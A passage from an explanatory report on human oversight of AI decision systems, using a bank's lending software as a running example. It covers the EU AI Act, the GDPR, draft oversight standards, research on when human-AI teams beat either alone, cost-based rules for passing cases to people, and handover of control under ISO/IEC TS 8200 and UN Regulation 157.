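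Other duties in Article 26 affect what the overseer sees and what happens when she finds a problem. According to the German technology association VDE, a deployer must ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, and must suspend use when certain risks arise. It must also monitor the system, report such risks and serious incidents, and keep the automatically generated logs it controls for at least six months. Before using a high-risk system at work, an employer must inform the affected workers and their representatives. Deployers of many high-risk systems must also tell people when the system is used to make or help make decisions about them.

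A financial institution fulfils the duty to monitor by complying with the internal governance rules in EU financial services law, but it must still assign a competent overseer.

### When the rules apply

Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, along with the other main duties for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were late. It did not change the wording of either article.

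- **From 2 December 2027** they apply to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring, recruitment and remote biometric identification. The original date was 2 August 2026.
- **From 2 August 2028** they apply to high-risk AI in regulated products under Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices.
- **By 2 August 2030** providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply even if the systems were already in use.

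For machinery, the Commission must add equivalent requirements for high-risk AI to the EU's separate machinery rules, and these requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

For private deployers, systems already on the market are exempt indefinitely unless their design changes significantly after the relevant date. The exemption depends on when the first unit of a type and model reached the market, so a bank could install software in 2029 that first went on sale in 2027 and still benefit, provided the design had stayed the same. The definition of a significant change is therefore important, above all for software that learns during use.

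The European Union also softened the Act's general duty on AI literacy. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a specific level. Overseers of high-risk systems must still be competent and trained, because Article 26 requires this separately.

The Commission has yet to issue guidelines on how to apply both articles. Its May 2026 draft covers only which systems are high-risk (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*). Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the Act's current wording with the amendments marked.

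### Meaningful human involvement under the GDPR

A bank cannot wait until December 2027 to consider human involvement, because Article 22 of the older General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies. That article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's recitals give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

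A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so companies could easily avoid it if one click by an employee made a decision partly human. In joint guidelines in 2018, EU data protection authorities said that human involvement must be meaningful and not a token gesture. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. Someone who routinely applies the machine's result without any real influence on it does not count as human involvement.

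The loan officer from the first section would fail this test if her manager sent back every override until she agreed with the software, or if the screen showed her only a score and she had just fifteen seconds to read it. The rule may also apply to the software supplier, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

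Meaningful human involvement can put a decision outside the scope of Article 22 of the GDPR, but it never removes a system from the AI Act's high-risk category. The two laws apply together, because the AI Act leaves the GDPR's rights intact. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a separate law that would reword Article 22, so a company that relies on one of that article's exceptions should check the text in force.

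### The draft European standard on oversight

The draft European standard prEN 18229-3 is meant to give Article 14 its technical detail. According to BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, it contains terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for human oversight in any sector, and is primarily for providers, meaning organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service.

Older guides from AESIA and VDE refer to a different part of the series, prEN 18229-1, which was to cover logging, transparency and human oversight together. The draft in CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) limits Part 1 to logging. According to ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-3* (2026), Part 3 still covered both transparency and oversight in March 2026, but the title of the later draft names only oversight.

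The German standards institute, DIN, published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). A search in early December found no published result of the consultation. The standard therefore gives no presumption of conformity yet, and its clauses may still change.

Only the draft's scope and table of contents can be read without buying it. The account below follows the clause titles on DIN's contents page and explains the problem each one names, using invented examples. Readers cannot tell from the titles what the clauses require.

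#### Time, overload and infeasible intervention

Clause 5.2 connects oversight with risk management. It starts with the identification of risk scenarios and then turns to the **reaction timeframe**. An overseer can prevent a harm only if

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

where $t_{\text{harm}}$ is the time between the first sign of a problem and the harm itself. Suppose the lending software produces a batch of faulty refusals at four o'clock and sends them at five. If the officer needs 40 minutes to notice, 15 to decide and 10 to stop the batch, she is five minutes too late. She has a working stop button and the authority to use it, and the customers still get the letters.

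Another subclause covers cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. The automatic protection in the power grid that Fan and colleagues describe is one example, because it responds faster than an operator could. A buyer of a fast system should read this subclause first to learn which safeguards the provider must supply in place of timely human intervention.

The subclause on overload and conflict covers problems that Article 14 leaves out. An officer who receives 90 alerts in an hour but can examine only 30 is overloaded, however well each alert is designed. "Conflict" could refer to overseers who give contradictory instructions, or to one overseer with competing duties. Clause 5.2 also covers selecting and documenting measures and reviewing who is assigned to oversee what.

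#### Three families of measures

Clause 5.3 sorts oversight measures into three categories, each with a different weakness.

- **Retrospective review** takes place after the output. An officer might examine a sample of last week's refusals. She can correct some of them and report a pattern, but the applicants have already received the letters.
- **Alert-triggered intervention** begins when a signal calls on a person, for example when the refusal rate for one district jumps. The overseer's time goes to the cases that seem to need it, but an error that triggers no alert never reaches her.
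- **Continuous monitoring** has a person watch the system as it runs. She may notice something that nobody wrote an alert for, provided that her attention holds through long periods in which nothing happens.

None of the three titles describes a human in the loop, the arrangement a loan officer usually works under. Many organisations use this arrangement, so it will matter to them whether the draft treats it as a form of monitoring or covers it elsewhere.

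Clause 5.4 deals with measures that the deployer carries out, which Article 14 allows. Its subclauses cover the conditions for using these measures, limits to the residual risk, and notifications. Some limit is needed because a provider could otherwise leave a hazard in the product and write in the manual that the customer's staff should watch for it.

#### Automation bias and the overseer's tools

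Clause 5.5 has one subclause on awareness of automation bias and another on testing for it. The second could go further than Article 14, which mentions only awareness. A test can show that overseers follow wrong outputs even though they have all read the warning. The test's usefulness will depend largely on who has to run it, since a provider's test with its own staff may reveal little about overseers in a busy bank branch.

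Clause 5.6 covers training material for "designated persons", the draft's term for overseers, and support for interpreting outputs. Clause 5.7 names four functions through which overseers intervene. These would work differently at the bank.

- **Disregard:** the officer sets the software's score aside and assesses the applicant from the file.
- **Override:** she enters "approve" where the software recommended "reject", and her decision replaces the output.
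- **Reverse:** she undoes a refusal that has already taken effect and reopens the application.
- **Safe state transition:** she stops the software, and new applications wait in a queue until someone can handle them.

A product may have only some of these functions. Software that lets the officer override a recommendation may have no way to recall a letter or restore a customer's place in the queue. Stopping a system is not always safe. A queue of loan applications can usually wait until morning, but an insulin pump, one of AESIA's examples, may endanger a patient if it switches off.

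#### Biometric identification and documentation

Clause 5.8 supplements the two-person check. Its first subclause concerns technical measures to prevent unreviewed identification outputs, which suggests a barrier in the software as well as a rule for staff. Other subclauses cover the review process and its interface, documentation, reviewers' competence, and mechanisms to keep reviewers independent. A second reviewer must be independent to reduce errors rather than repeat them, so this clause could add a great deal to the Act.

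Clause 6 covers the instructions for use and the technical documentation. An informative annex maps parts of the standard to the corresponding requirements of the AI Act.

### The international projects

Two international projects also address human oversight. One is ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), which is meant to help organisations of every type control and monitor AI systems throughout their life cycle. It extends ISO/IEC TS 8200, the specification on controllability. A 12-week ballot on the draft opened on 24 November 2025, and a search found no later stage. As guidance, it would recommend practices but not set requirements.

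The other project, ISO/IEC 25880, is the planned standard on human-machine teaming in organisations, mentioned in the previous section. ISO/IEC registered it as a new project on 17 June 2026, so a finished standard is probably years away.

Neither document would be binding by itself, but a contract or a regulator could make either one compulsory. Following one of them would give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act only if the European bodies adopted it and a reference to it appeared in the Official Journal.

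### Is the combination of person and machine still unregulated?

Alibašić argues that existing frameworks "regulate the machine" and "invoke the human" without governing how the two interact. He examined the AI Act, the voluntary risk management framework of the US standards institute NIST, and ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation. He gives the example of two cities that use the same AI software to help set their budgets. Analysts review every recommendation in one city and only the outliers in the other. Both cities may satisfy Article 14, although the risks differ.

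The example is sound, but the general claim goes too far, because the law does regulate the overseer's role, even if broadly. Article 26 covers the overseer's competence, authority and support, and the GDPR's test concerns her actual influence on a decision.

The European draft, published three months after Alibašić's paper, weakens the criticism further because it covers reaction time, overload, automation bias and the independence of reviewers, all of which depend on how people and machines work together. But the draft is written mainly for providers, and the bank decides how many files each officer handles.

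No clause title in the draft concerns how to divide decisions between person and machine, a gap Alibašić calls the "role allocation vacuum". None mentions testing whether the overseer and the system together make better decisions than the system alone. ISO/IEC 25880 could fill the first gap, since it addresses organisations directly. Alibašić recommended that the international committee for AI standards take up a project on hybrid intelligence, and the committee registered 25880 less than six weeks after his paper appeared.

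Alibašić's own proposal for dividing the work shows why a standard on this would be hard to write. Outputs with a calibrated confidence of at least 0.85 could be processed mainly automatically, with periodic audits. Those from 0.60 to 0.84 would need joint deliberation, and a person would lead on the rest. "Calibrated" means that outputs with a stated confidence of 0.85 are right 85 per cent of the time, so of 1,000 loan decisions at exactly that level, about 150 would be wrong, and no officer would have looked at them individually. He presents the thresholds as illustrative defaults and says the framework still needs testing in practice. A bank that adopted them would first have to decide how many unreviewed errors it could justify to its customers.

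| Document | Status in early December 2026 | Whom it binds | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | In force | Organisations that make significant decisions about people by automated means | No solely automated decision unless an exception applies; human intervention on request where the exception is contract or consent |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system | Providers of high-risk systems; deployers through the two-person check | A design that people can effectively oversee; separate confirmation by two people for remote biometric identification |
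| AI Act, Article 26 | Same dates | Deployers of high-risk systems | Competent, trained and supported overseers with authority; monitoring, and suspension when certain risks arise |
| prEN 18229-3 | Draft; enquiry result not found | Nobody; voluntary even after citation | Clauses on reaction time, oversight measures, automation bias and intervention functions |
| AESIA's oversight guide | Published December 2025 | Nobody | Recommendations, including training and a forced error mode |
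| ISO/IEC 42105 | Draft; ballot opened November 2025, no later stage found | Nobody | Guidance on human control and monitoring |
| ISO/IEC 25880 | New project since June 2026 | Nobody | Planned requirements for organisations that use human-machine teaming |

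## Deciding which parts of a decision to give to the machine

The rules described so far largely let the organisation that uses the system decide how to divide a decision between person and machine. It should do this before it designs screens or trains overseers, because the division determines how many cases each person sees, what she knows when she sees them and whether she can still prevent a mistake.

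### Four arrangements

A bank with lending software and loan officers has four main options for dividing decisions between them. These options are more specific than Li and colleagues' human-led, machine-led and joint modes because they specify who acts on each case and in what order. The table gives invented workloads for 1,000 applications.

| Arrangement | Who settles the case | Files an officer reads |
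|---|---|---|
| The machine advises | The officer, after seeing the recommendation | 1,000 |
| The person judges first | The officer, who records her own view, then sees the software's and may revise hers | 1,000, some of them twice |
| The machine passes on uncertain cases | The software, or the officer where the software is unsure | 150 |
| The person samples finished decisions | The software | 50, after the decision |

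When the machine only advises, the officer still makes every decision. This arrangement also fits the GDPR's requirement for meaningful human involvement, provided she really considers each file. However, *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), which deals with content moderation, argues that the arrangement does not scale because a person has to make each decision. The officer also sees the recommendation before she has formed a view, so she may read the file looking for reasons to agree.

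If she judges first, the software can't influence her initial view. The bank also gets a record of what she and the software would each have decided alone, which it needs to find out whether combining their judgments is worthwhile. But she still has to read every file, and she may be reluctant to change her mind once she has committed herself.

Sending only uncertain cases to the officer saves most of the officer's time and leaves the rest for cases where the software is most likely to be wrong. This works only if the software has low confidence when it is wrong.

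Sampling is the cheapest option. It can show how often the software goes wrong and for whom, but it corrects few errors. If 60 of the 1,000 decisions are wrong, a random sample of 50 will contain about three of them, and the other 57 or so will stand. Sampling suits decisions where a mistake does little harm or is easy to reverse, such as the order in which the bank answers enquiries. The experiments described below did not test sampling, so the argument for it rests on cost.

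A bank can combine these options. Officers could decide the uncertain cases and also check a sample of the rest to catch mistakes the software did not flag. The bank can also choose a different option for each stage of a decision, such as letting software read income from payslips by itself while an officer judges the business plan.

### When a combination beats both parties

A person and a machine together are more accurate than either alone only if their errors differ and someone can tell, often enough, which of them is right. Suppose the officer and the software each decide 90 of 100 cases correctly. If they fail on the same ten, choosing between their answers can't produce more than 90 correct decisions. If they fail on different cases, someone who always chose the right answer would get all 100 right, but someone who tossed a coin whenever the two disagreed would get only about 90.

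Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, put this condition into mathematical form. In the simplest case, the final decision never departs from an answer on which person and machine agree, so only disagreements matter. Two differences then decide the result:

$$\text{accuracy}_{\text{team}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{machine}} = \Pr(\text{person rightly overrides}) - \Pr(\text{person wrongly overrides})$$

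$$\text{accuracy}_{\text{team}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{person}} = \Pr(\text{person rightly gives way}) - \Pr(\text{person wrongly gives way})$$

The team outperforms both the person and the machine only if both differences are positive. The loan officer who overrides the machine rightly 15 times and wrongly 25 times makes the first difference negative, no matter how wisely she defers to it in other cases.

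Campagner and colleagues applied the condition to seven sets of clinical data in which doctors and other medical staff judged each case first and then saw the output of a real or simulated AI system. The team of staff and AI did better than both the staff alone and the AI alone in only three sets. In one of these, 21 endoscopists diagnosed bowel lesions from video clips. The endoscopists alone were right in 77 per cent of cases, the AI in 73 per cent and the team in 80 per cent. When the endoscopists kept their own view against the AI, they were right 954 times and wrong 251 times. By contrast, 12 radiologists reading knee scans were right in 76 per cent of cases alone and 77 per cent with a simulated AI, which was itself right in 80 per cent. When they kept their own view against the AI, they were right 202 times and wrong 238 times.

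In the four data sets where Campagner and colleagues found that the team did not beat both the clinicians and the AI working alone, the clinicians kept their own view in roughly 68 to 87 per cent of disagreements. Their problem was holding on to too many wrong judgements, not deferring too much. This explanation fits the counts better than the paper's "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. A more accurate AI also leaves fewer errors to correct, so any given override is more likely to be a mistake.

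As a person and an AI both become more accurate, it gets harder for them to do better together than either would alone. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) calculates, for one statistical model of confidence, that if both are 80 per cent accurate, the correlation between their errors must be below 0.8 for the team to gain. This limit falls towards zero as both approach perfect accuracy. Real systems may not meet such conditions. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that, on a range of forecasting benchmarks, current models did not have the error pattern its own theory requires, and that prompting them to err differently from people had limited effect.

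People also tend not to account for the overlap between their own information and the AI's, the researcher Alex Moehring told MIT IDE, a research initiative on the digital economy. If an officer and the software both rely on the same credit file, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Moehring suggests training AI to focus on information that the person is not already using. In the model in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), when the overlap is substantial, this neglect means that a person and an AI together do better than either alone only if the AI's capability is in a middle range. A weaker AI makes the person's decisions worse, and a stronger one does better without the person.

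### What experiments have found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the best-known evidence on how often combining people with AI succeeds. It pools 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It compares them using Hedges' g, the difference between two average performances divided by the standard deviation of the scores. A g of 0.5 means that the combination did better by half a standard deviation, and a negative g means that it did worse.

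| Combination compared with | Experiments covered | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | All | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two | All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two | Deciding tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two | Creating tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two | People were better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
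| The better of the two | AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

Participants in deciding tasks chose from a fixed set of options, while those in creating tasks produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The gain for creating is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between deciding and creating was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that creating lets people supply the ideas while AI fills in routine content. In most of the deciding tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers.

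Choosing between your own judgement and the AI's is difficult if you are less accurate than the AI. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues cite, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 per cent accuracy, the AI with 73 per cent, and the two together with 69 per cent. With the same set-up and an AI that was again 73 per cent accurate, people identified birds with 81 per cent accuracy alone and 90 per cent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

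Those experiments are dated because they mostly used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), by the same researchers, covers only generative AI. It used AI agents to find and read the studies and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to appear, so many of the models in it are probably weaker than those now in use.

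#### Stronger models and uncertain cases

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) compared several of the arrangements directly. Participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true, with or without a probability estimate from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers used a first round with 1,501 people to predict each design's accuracy, and the accuracy in a second round was within 1.6 percentage points of the predictions.

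People alone would get 67.3 per cent of statements right, and GPT-4o alone 73.3 per cent. Showing people the AI's probability for every statement gave 73.5 per cent, barely more than the AI alone. In the best design, which reached 75.1 per cent, the AI judged the statements it was confident about and people judged the rest. When the AI rated a statement as equally likely to be true or false, people were right 62 per cent of the time. They could search the web, while GPT-4o could not.

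That advantage shrinks with a stronger model. In a 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues combined their data on people with probabilities from a much newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The best design passed a much smaller but still substantial share of statements to people, and it was only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, reached a similar result with GPT-5-mini and more than 420 lay participants. Their questions covered general and expert knowledge, long texts and the detection of deception. Sending questions to people according to confidence raised accuracy from 68.9 to 69.3 per cent, which was not a statistically significant gain. The AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9 per cent of questions, and the AI's confidence did not reliably identify these questions. Experts might have done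 better, particularly on the specialist questions.

Results were more encouraging in a trial of 105,934 women in Sweden's breast-screening programme, reported by Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2026) in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The radiologists also used the software to help them detect cancers. Screening found 80.5 per cent of cancers in this group, against 73.8 per cent with the standard two readers, and the rate of false alarms was the same. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports a 44 per cent reduction in reading work.

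The software in this trial determined how much human attention each case received, but a radiologist still read every mammogram. This is a useful compromise for an organisation that wants a person involved in every case but can't give every case equal scrutiny. The trial had no group that relied on AI alone, so it can't show whether radiologists using the software were more accurate than the software by itself.

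#### Dividing a case into parts

An organisation can also split a single case into subtasks. In the 2026 meta-analysis, human-AI combinations that did this performed better than other combinations, whether measured against people alone or against the better of the person and the AI working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as something to test in further experiments, because the studies also differed in other ways.

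Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini break the questions it was least confident about into subtasks, about nine per question on average, and people answered the subtasks it was unsure of. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts but did not change on questions about detecting deception. For the deception questions, the model wrote subtasks about the topic of a conversation, such as gardening advice, but none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. A bank could make the same mistake if it assigned the checks on income, debts and collateral to software or staff but didn't ask anyone whether the application as a whole looks fraudulent.

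### A rule for passing a case to a person

If the software decides most cases itself, the bank needs a threshold for passing one to an officer. Let $p$ be the probability that the software's decision on this case is wrong and $h$ the probability that the officer's would be. Her review costs $c$, and a wrong decision costs $L$. Leaving the case with the software costs $pL$ on average, and passing it on costs $c + hL$. Passing it on is therefore cheaper when

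$$pL > c + hL \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > h + \frac{c}{L}$$

Suppose the officer is wrong in 8 per cent of cases, a review costs 10 euros and a wrong decision costs 200. The threshold is 0.08 + 10/200 = 0.13. At $p$ = 0.20, the average cost is 40 euros if the software decides and 26 if the officer does, so the case goes to her. At $p$ = 0.10, the software's average cost falls to 20 euros and the case stays with the software. The officer would be slightly more accurate, but the improvement is worth less than the cost of her review.

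An error threshold of 0.13 corresponds to a confidence of 0.87, close to the 0.85 that Alibašić offered as an illustrative default, but this agreement depends on the costs. The threshold falls to 0.09 if a wrong decision costs 1,000 euros and rises to 0.58 if it costs 20 euros. At 0.58 the officer sees no cases, because well-calibrated software that picks the more likely of two options is never more than 50 per cent likely to be wrong.

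The value of $L$ is partly a moral choice. A bank that counts only its own losses will set a low $L$ for wrongly refusing a good customer, so it will send few refusals to an officer. If it also counts the applicant's loss, it will send more. It can use different values of $L$ for wrong refusals and wrong approvals.

#### When the machine's confidence is wrong

The rule needs the true probability of error, but the bank has only the software's estimate. If the software reports 0.05 for a case where the true figure is 0.20, it keeps the case and the bank pays 40 euros on average instead of 26.

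The software's reported confidence can be right on average but wrong for a particular group of applicants. Suppose it reports an error probability of 0.10 for each of 1,000 applications. It makes 40 mistakes among 800 employees and 60 among 200 self-employed applicants. That is 100 mistakes in 1,000, so the software looks perfectly calibrated, and the rule leaves every case with it. But its error rate for the self-employed is 0.30, far above the threshold. Sending those 200 files to an officer would save 34 euros each, or 6,800 in total. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) shows that calibrated predictions alone can't, in general, identify where each party has the advantage. The bank therefore has to compare decisions with outcomes for each kind of applicant.

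In some tasks, an AI's confidence may contain no useful information. In Xu and colleagues' tests of deception, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

#### When the person's errors follow the machine's

The rule also assumes that the officer's error rate is the same on the cases she receives as on all cases. But the software sends her the difficult ones, which may be difficult for her too. On the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, unaided people were right 28.4 per cent of the time and the AI was right 37.7 per cent. If the officer's error rate on the cases she receives is 0.25 instead of 0.08, the threshold rises from 0.13 to 0.30.

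Her errors may also copy the software's. Suppose she sees its recommendation and, in a share $s$ of cases, accepts it without checking. Her error rate becomes $sp + (1-s)h$, and the condition for passing on a case becomes

$$p > h + \frac{c}{(1-s)L}$$

With the original figures, the threshold is 0.18 if she accepts half the recommendations unchecked and 0.33 if she accepts four-fifths. If she accepts four-fifths, a case with $p$ = 0.20 would cost about 45 euros with her and 40 without her, so the bank would be paying extra for a review that mostly repeats the software's answer.

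The bank can reduce this risk by hiding the software's recommendation on the cases it passes to officers. In the fact-checking experiment, this lowered the predicted accuracy of the best design only from 75.1 to 74.8 per cent. The loss could be larger where the software has information that the officer can't get elsewhere. Whether or not it hides the recommendation, the bank should measure $h$ on the files that officers actually receive, with the screen they use.

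### Reasons for human decision other than accuracy

So far, the only measures of a good decision have been whether it is correct and cheap. Many people would object that this leaves out why they want a human to decide. In *Toward Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) hold that people should keep the final say over key decisions, especially those involving ethical judgement or strategic choice. Vaccaro and colleagues also accept that legal, ethical or safety reasons can rule out full automation. In such cases they consider it appropriate to compare human-AI combinations with people alone, and the combinations do well by that measure.

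The main reasons for human control call for different arrangements. **Dignity**, on one view, entitles an applicant to have another person consider her circumstances before the bank turns her down. This requires an officer to look at her case first, so reviewing only a sample of cases would not be enough. **Contestability** means that she can take an objection to someone who can understand it and change the result. That requires a person after the decision, but software can make the first decision alone. **Responsibility** requires someone who can fairly answer for the outcome. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, this could be a manager who understands the software and chose to use it, and need not be an officer who handles each case.

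When the machine alone is more accurate, keeping a person in each decision leads to more errors, and the bank should work out how many. Suppose the software alone is wrong in 6 per cent of cases and an officer using it is wrong in 8 per cent. Over 10,000 applications, having officers decide then means 200 more errors. Some of these affect the applicants whose dignity human decision is meant to protect, and an applicant whom an officer wrongly refuses may reasonably say that she would have preferred the software.

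The bank can often keep the principle and reduce the number of errors that human review adds. It could let the software approve loans by itself and have an officer consider every proposed refusal. If the software proposes 2,000 refusals and the officer's extra error rate is the same for these, the number of additional errors falls from 200 to 40. The bank should also look at which errors she prevents. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a person who reduces rare but exceptionally harmful mistakes may be worth including, even when the AI is more accurate.

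Some decisions have no correct answer against which to measure the person or the software. A bank can eventually see whether a borrower repaid, but whether it should give a bereaved family another three months depends on its obligations to them. The rule for passing on cases does not apply to such decisions, because it requires an estimate of the probability of error. The bank has to identify them in advance and send them to a person, whatever confidence the software reports.

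## Designing the handover of control

Once an organisation has divided a decision between person and machine, it needs a way to transfer control between them while the system is running. A car that can no longer detect the lane markings has to return the steering to its driver. A loan officer who notices a run of wrong refusals has to take over from the lending software before the letters go out. The technical specification *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (ISO/IEC TS 8200, 2024) offers a general model of these transfers.

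### What makes a system controllable

Under TS 8200, an AI system is controllable if it can show its state clearly enough for a controller to control it, and if it can accept and execute the controller's instructions, which then change its state. Lending software with a stop button but no display of what it is doing fails the first condition, while software with a detailed dashboard that a loan officer can only look at fails the second.

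A state is a stage of the system's operation, such as scoring applications, holding letters in a queue or standing still. ISO/IEC recommends that designers define states that are meaningful to the business, last long enough to be tested and are visible to qualified people, for example through logs. A safe state neither involves nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. All other states are unsafe, including those whose safety is uncertain.

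A system can fail at its job and still be in a safe state. In the specification's example, an AI system blocks a loan because it wrongly predicts that the applicant won't repay, but this failure doesn't mean that the system has entered an unsafe state. The applicant could reasonably disagree, since being wrongly refused a loan is an unwanted consequence for her. A bank that uses this definition of a safe state therefore has to decide whose unwanted consequences count.

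Designers also can't list every state in advance because, as ISO/IEC points out, nobody can fully predict what a deep learning model may output. A dashboard built around the known states may look normal while the system is in a state that nobody anticipated.

The specification has a vocabulary for the handover itself. The lending examples are invented.

| Term | Meaning | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
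| Control point | A part of the system's interface where a control can be applied | The pause switch; the refusal threshold |
| Span of control | The control points that serve a specific purpose | To stop the letters: the pause switch and the mail queue |
| Engagement | A controller takes over a set of control points, possibly with a confirmation | The officer takes charge of the queue, and her screen confirms it |
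| Disengagement | A controller releases a set of control points | The scheduling program gives up the queue |
| Transfer of control | The change of controller, made up of engagement and disengagement | The queue passes from the program to the officer |
| Cost of control | The time, energy and other resources spent, and the effects on the surroundings | The officer's time, and a day's wait for the applicants |
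| Out-of-control state | An unsafe state in which the system cannot listen for or execute feasible instructions | The network fails, and the software goes on sending letters because the pause command never arrives |

After a transfer of control, the officer may hold every control point without applying any control. ISO/IEC counts control as effective only if it works as intended, uses the correct span of control and has acceptable side effects.

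Some side effects are permanent. A cutting machine can stop halfway through a sheet of metal, but the sheet stays cut. An instruction may also fail the first time, and the system can then need extra time to return to its original state and try again. Even a successful change may need a period of adjustment, as when a car's stability system adapts to a higher speed. A handover plan should therefore include the time the system takes to settle in its new state, as well as the time until a person presses the button.

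The specification also has clauses on uncertainty during a transfer, estimating costs, collaborative control, levels of controllability, design, and verification and validation. One clause sets requirements for continuously learning systems, which need separate treatment because their behaviour can change after the designers define the states.

### The controller may be another machine

ISO/IEC defines a controller as an "authorized human or another external agent", so the controller need not be human. It treats a controllable AI system as two systems, one that does the AI's work and one that makes control possible, and counts the second as an external agent.

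A program that watched the lending software and paused it whenever refusals doubled could therefore be the controller. It would meet both conditions by receiving the software's state and issuing instructions that the software executed, even if no employee could see the state or use the pause switch. A supplier's statement that its product meets TS 8200 therefore does not show that a person is in control. A bank that wants human control should also ask the supplier which control points an employee can take over and what she will see when she does.

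A bank is sometimes right to use a program as the controller, particularly where people are too slow. But someone then has to be able to oversee that program, or the bank will have the same oversight problem with the controller.

### A handover from trigger to fallback

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets deadlines for a handover. It governs automated lane keeping systems, which steer, brake and accelerate without the driver's help at up to 130 km/h. They work only on roads that have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists. The figures below come from the 2023 text. The Council of the EU listed the regulation among those the UN vehicle forum might modify in June 2026, so a manufacturer should check the version in force.

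1. While the system drives, it checks that there is someone to take over. Sensors must detect at least two signs of an available driver, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, within the last 30 seconds. If they don't, the driver gets a warning, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds the handover begins.
2. Something triggers the handover. It may be a planned event such as a motorway exit, an unplanned one such as roadworks or missing lane markings, or a failure in the system.
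3. The car issues a "transition demand", a request that the driver take over. It switches off any film or game on its built-in screens and keeps driving. It must escalate the demand after four seconds at the latest.
4. The driver takes over by deactivating the system, which also confirms the transfer. Until she does, the demand continues.
5. If she doesn't respond, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", no earlier than ten seconds after the demand started. It puts on its hazard lights and brakes to a standstill in the least risky place it can reach. The driver can still take over while this is happening.

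After a severe failure, the car may start the manoeuvre immediately. Once it has stopped, it cannot move off again without manual input.

The driving system releases control only when the driver has taken it, so one of them is always driving. Many office handovers lack this protection. If a bank's lending software emails an officer about a suspicious batch and then sends the letters on schedule, the bank has requested a review but has no confirmation that the officer has taken over and no fallback if she hasn't. If she is on holiday, the letters will go out before she learns of the problem.

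The confirmation in step 4 shows only that the driver has switched the system off. She may not yet understand the traffic around her.

### The time budget

The earlier inequality for an overseer's reaction time, a subject that the draft European standard prEN 18229-3 also covers, had terms for noticing, deciding and acting. A handover needs two more, for understanding the situation and for the system's response to the person's action:

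$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} + t_{\text{system}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

The clock starts when the danger arises, so any delay before an alert counts as part of noticing.

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) when its sensors detect that roadworks block the lane 300 metres ahead. At that speed it reaches them in 10 seconds. Braking to a stop at 5 m/s² takes 90 metres, which the car would otherwise cover in 3 seconds, so braking uses up 3 of the 10 seconds. The other times in the table are invented.

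| Stage | Driver watching the road | Driver reading |
|---|---|---|
| Notices the demand | 1 s | 2 s |
| Understands the situation | 2 s | 5 s |
| Decides to brake | 1 s | 1 s |
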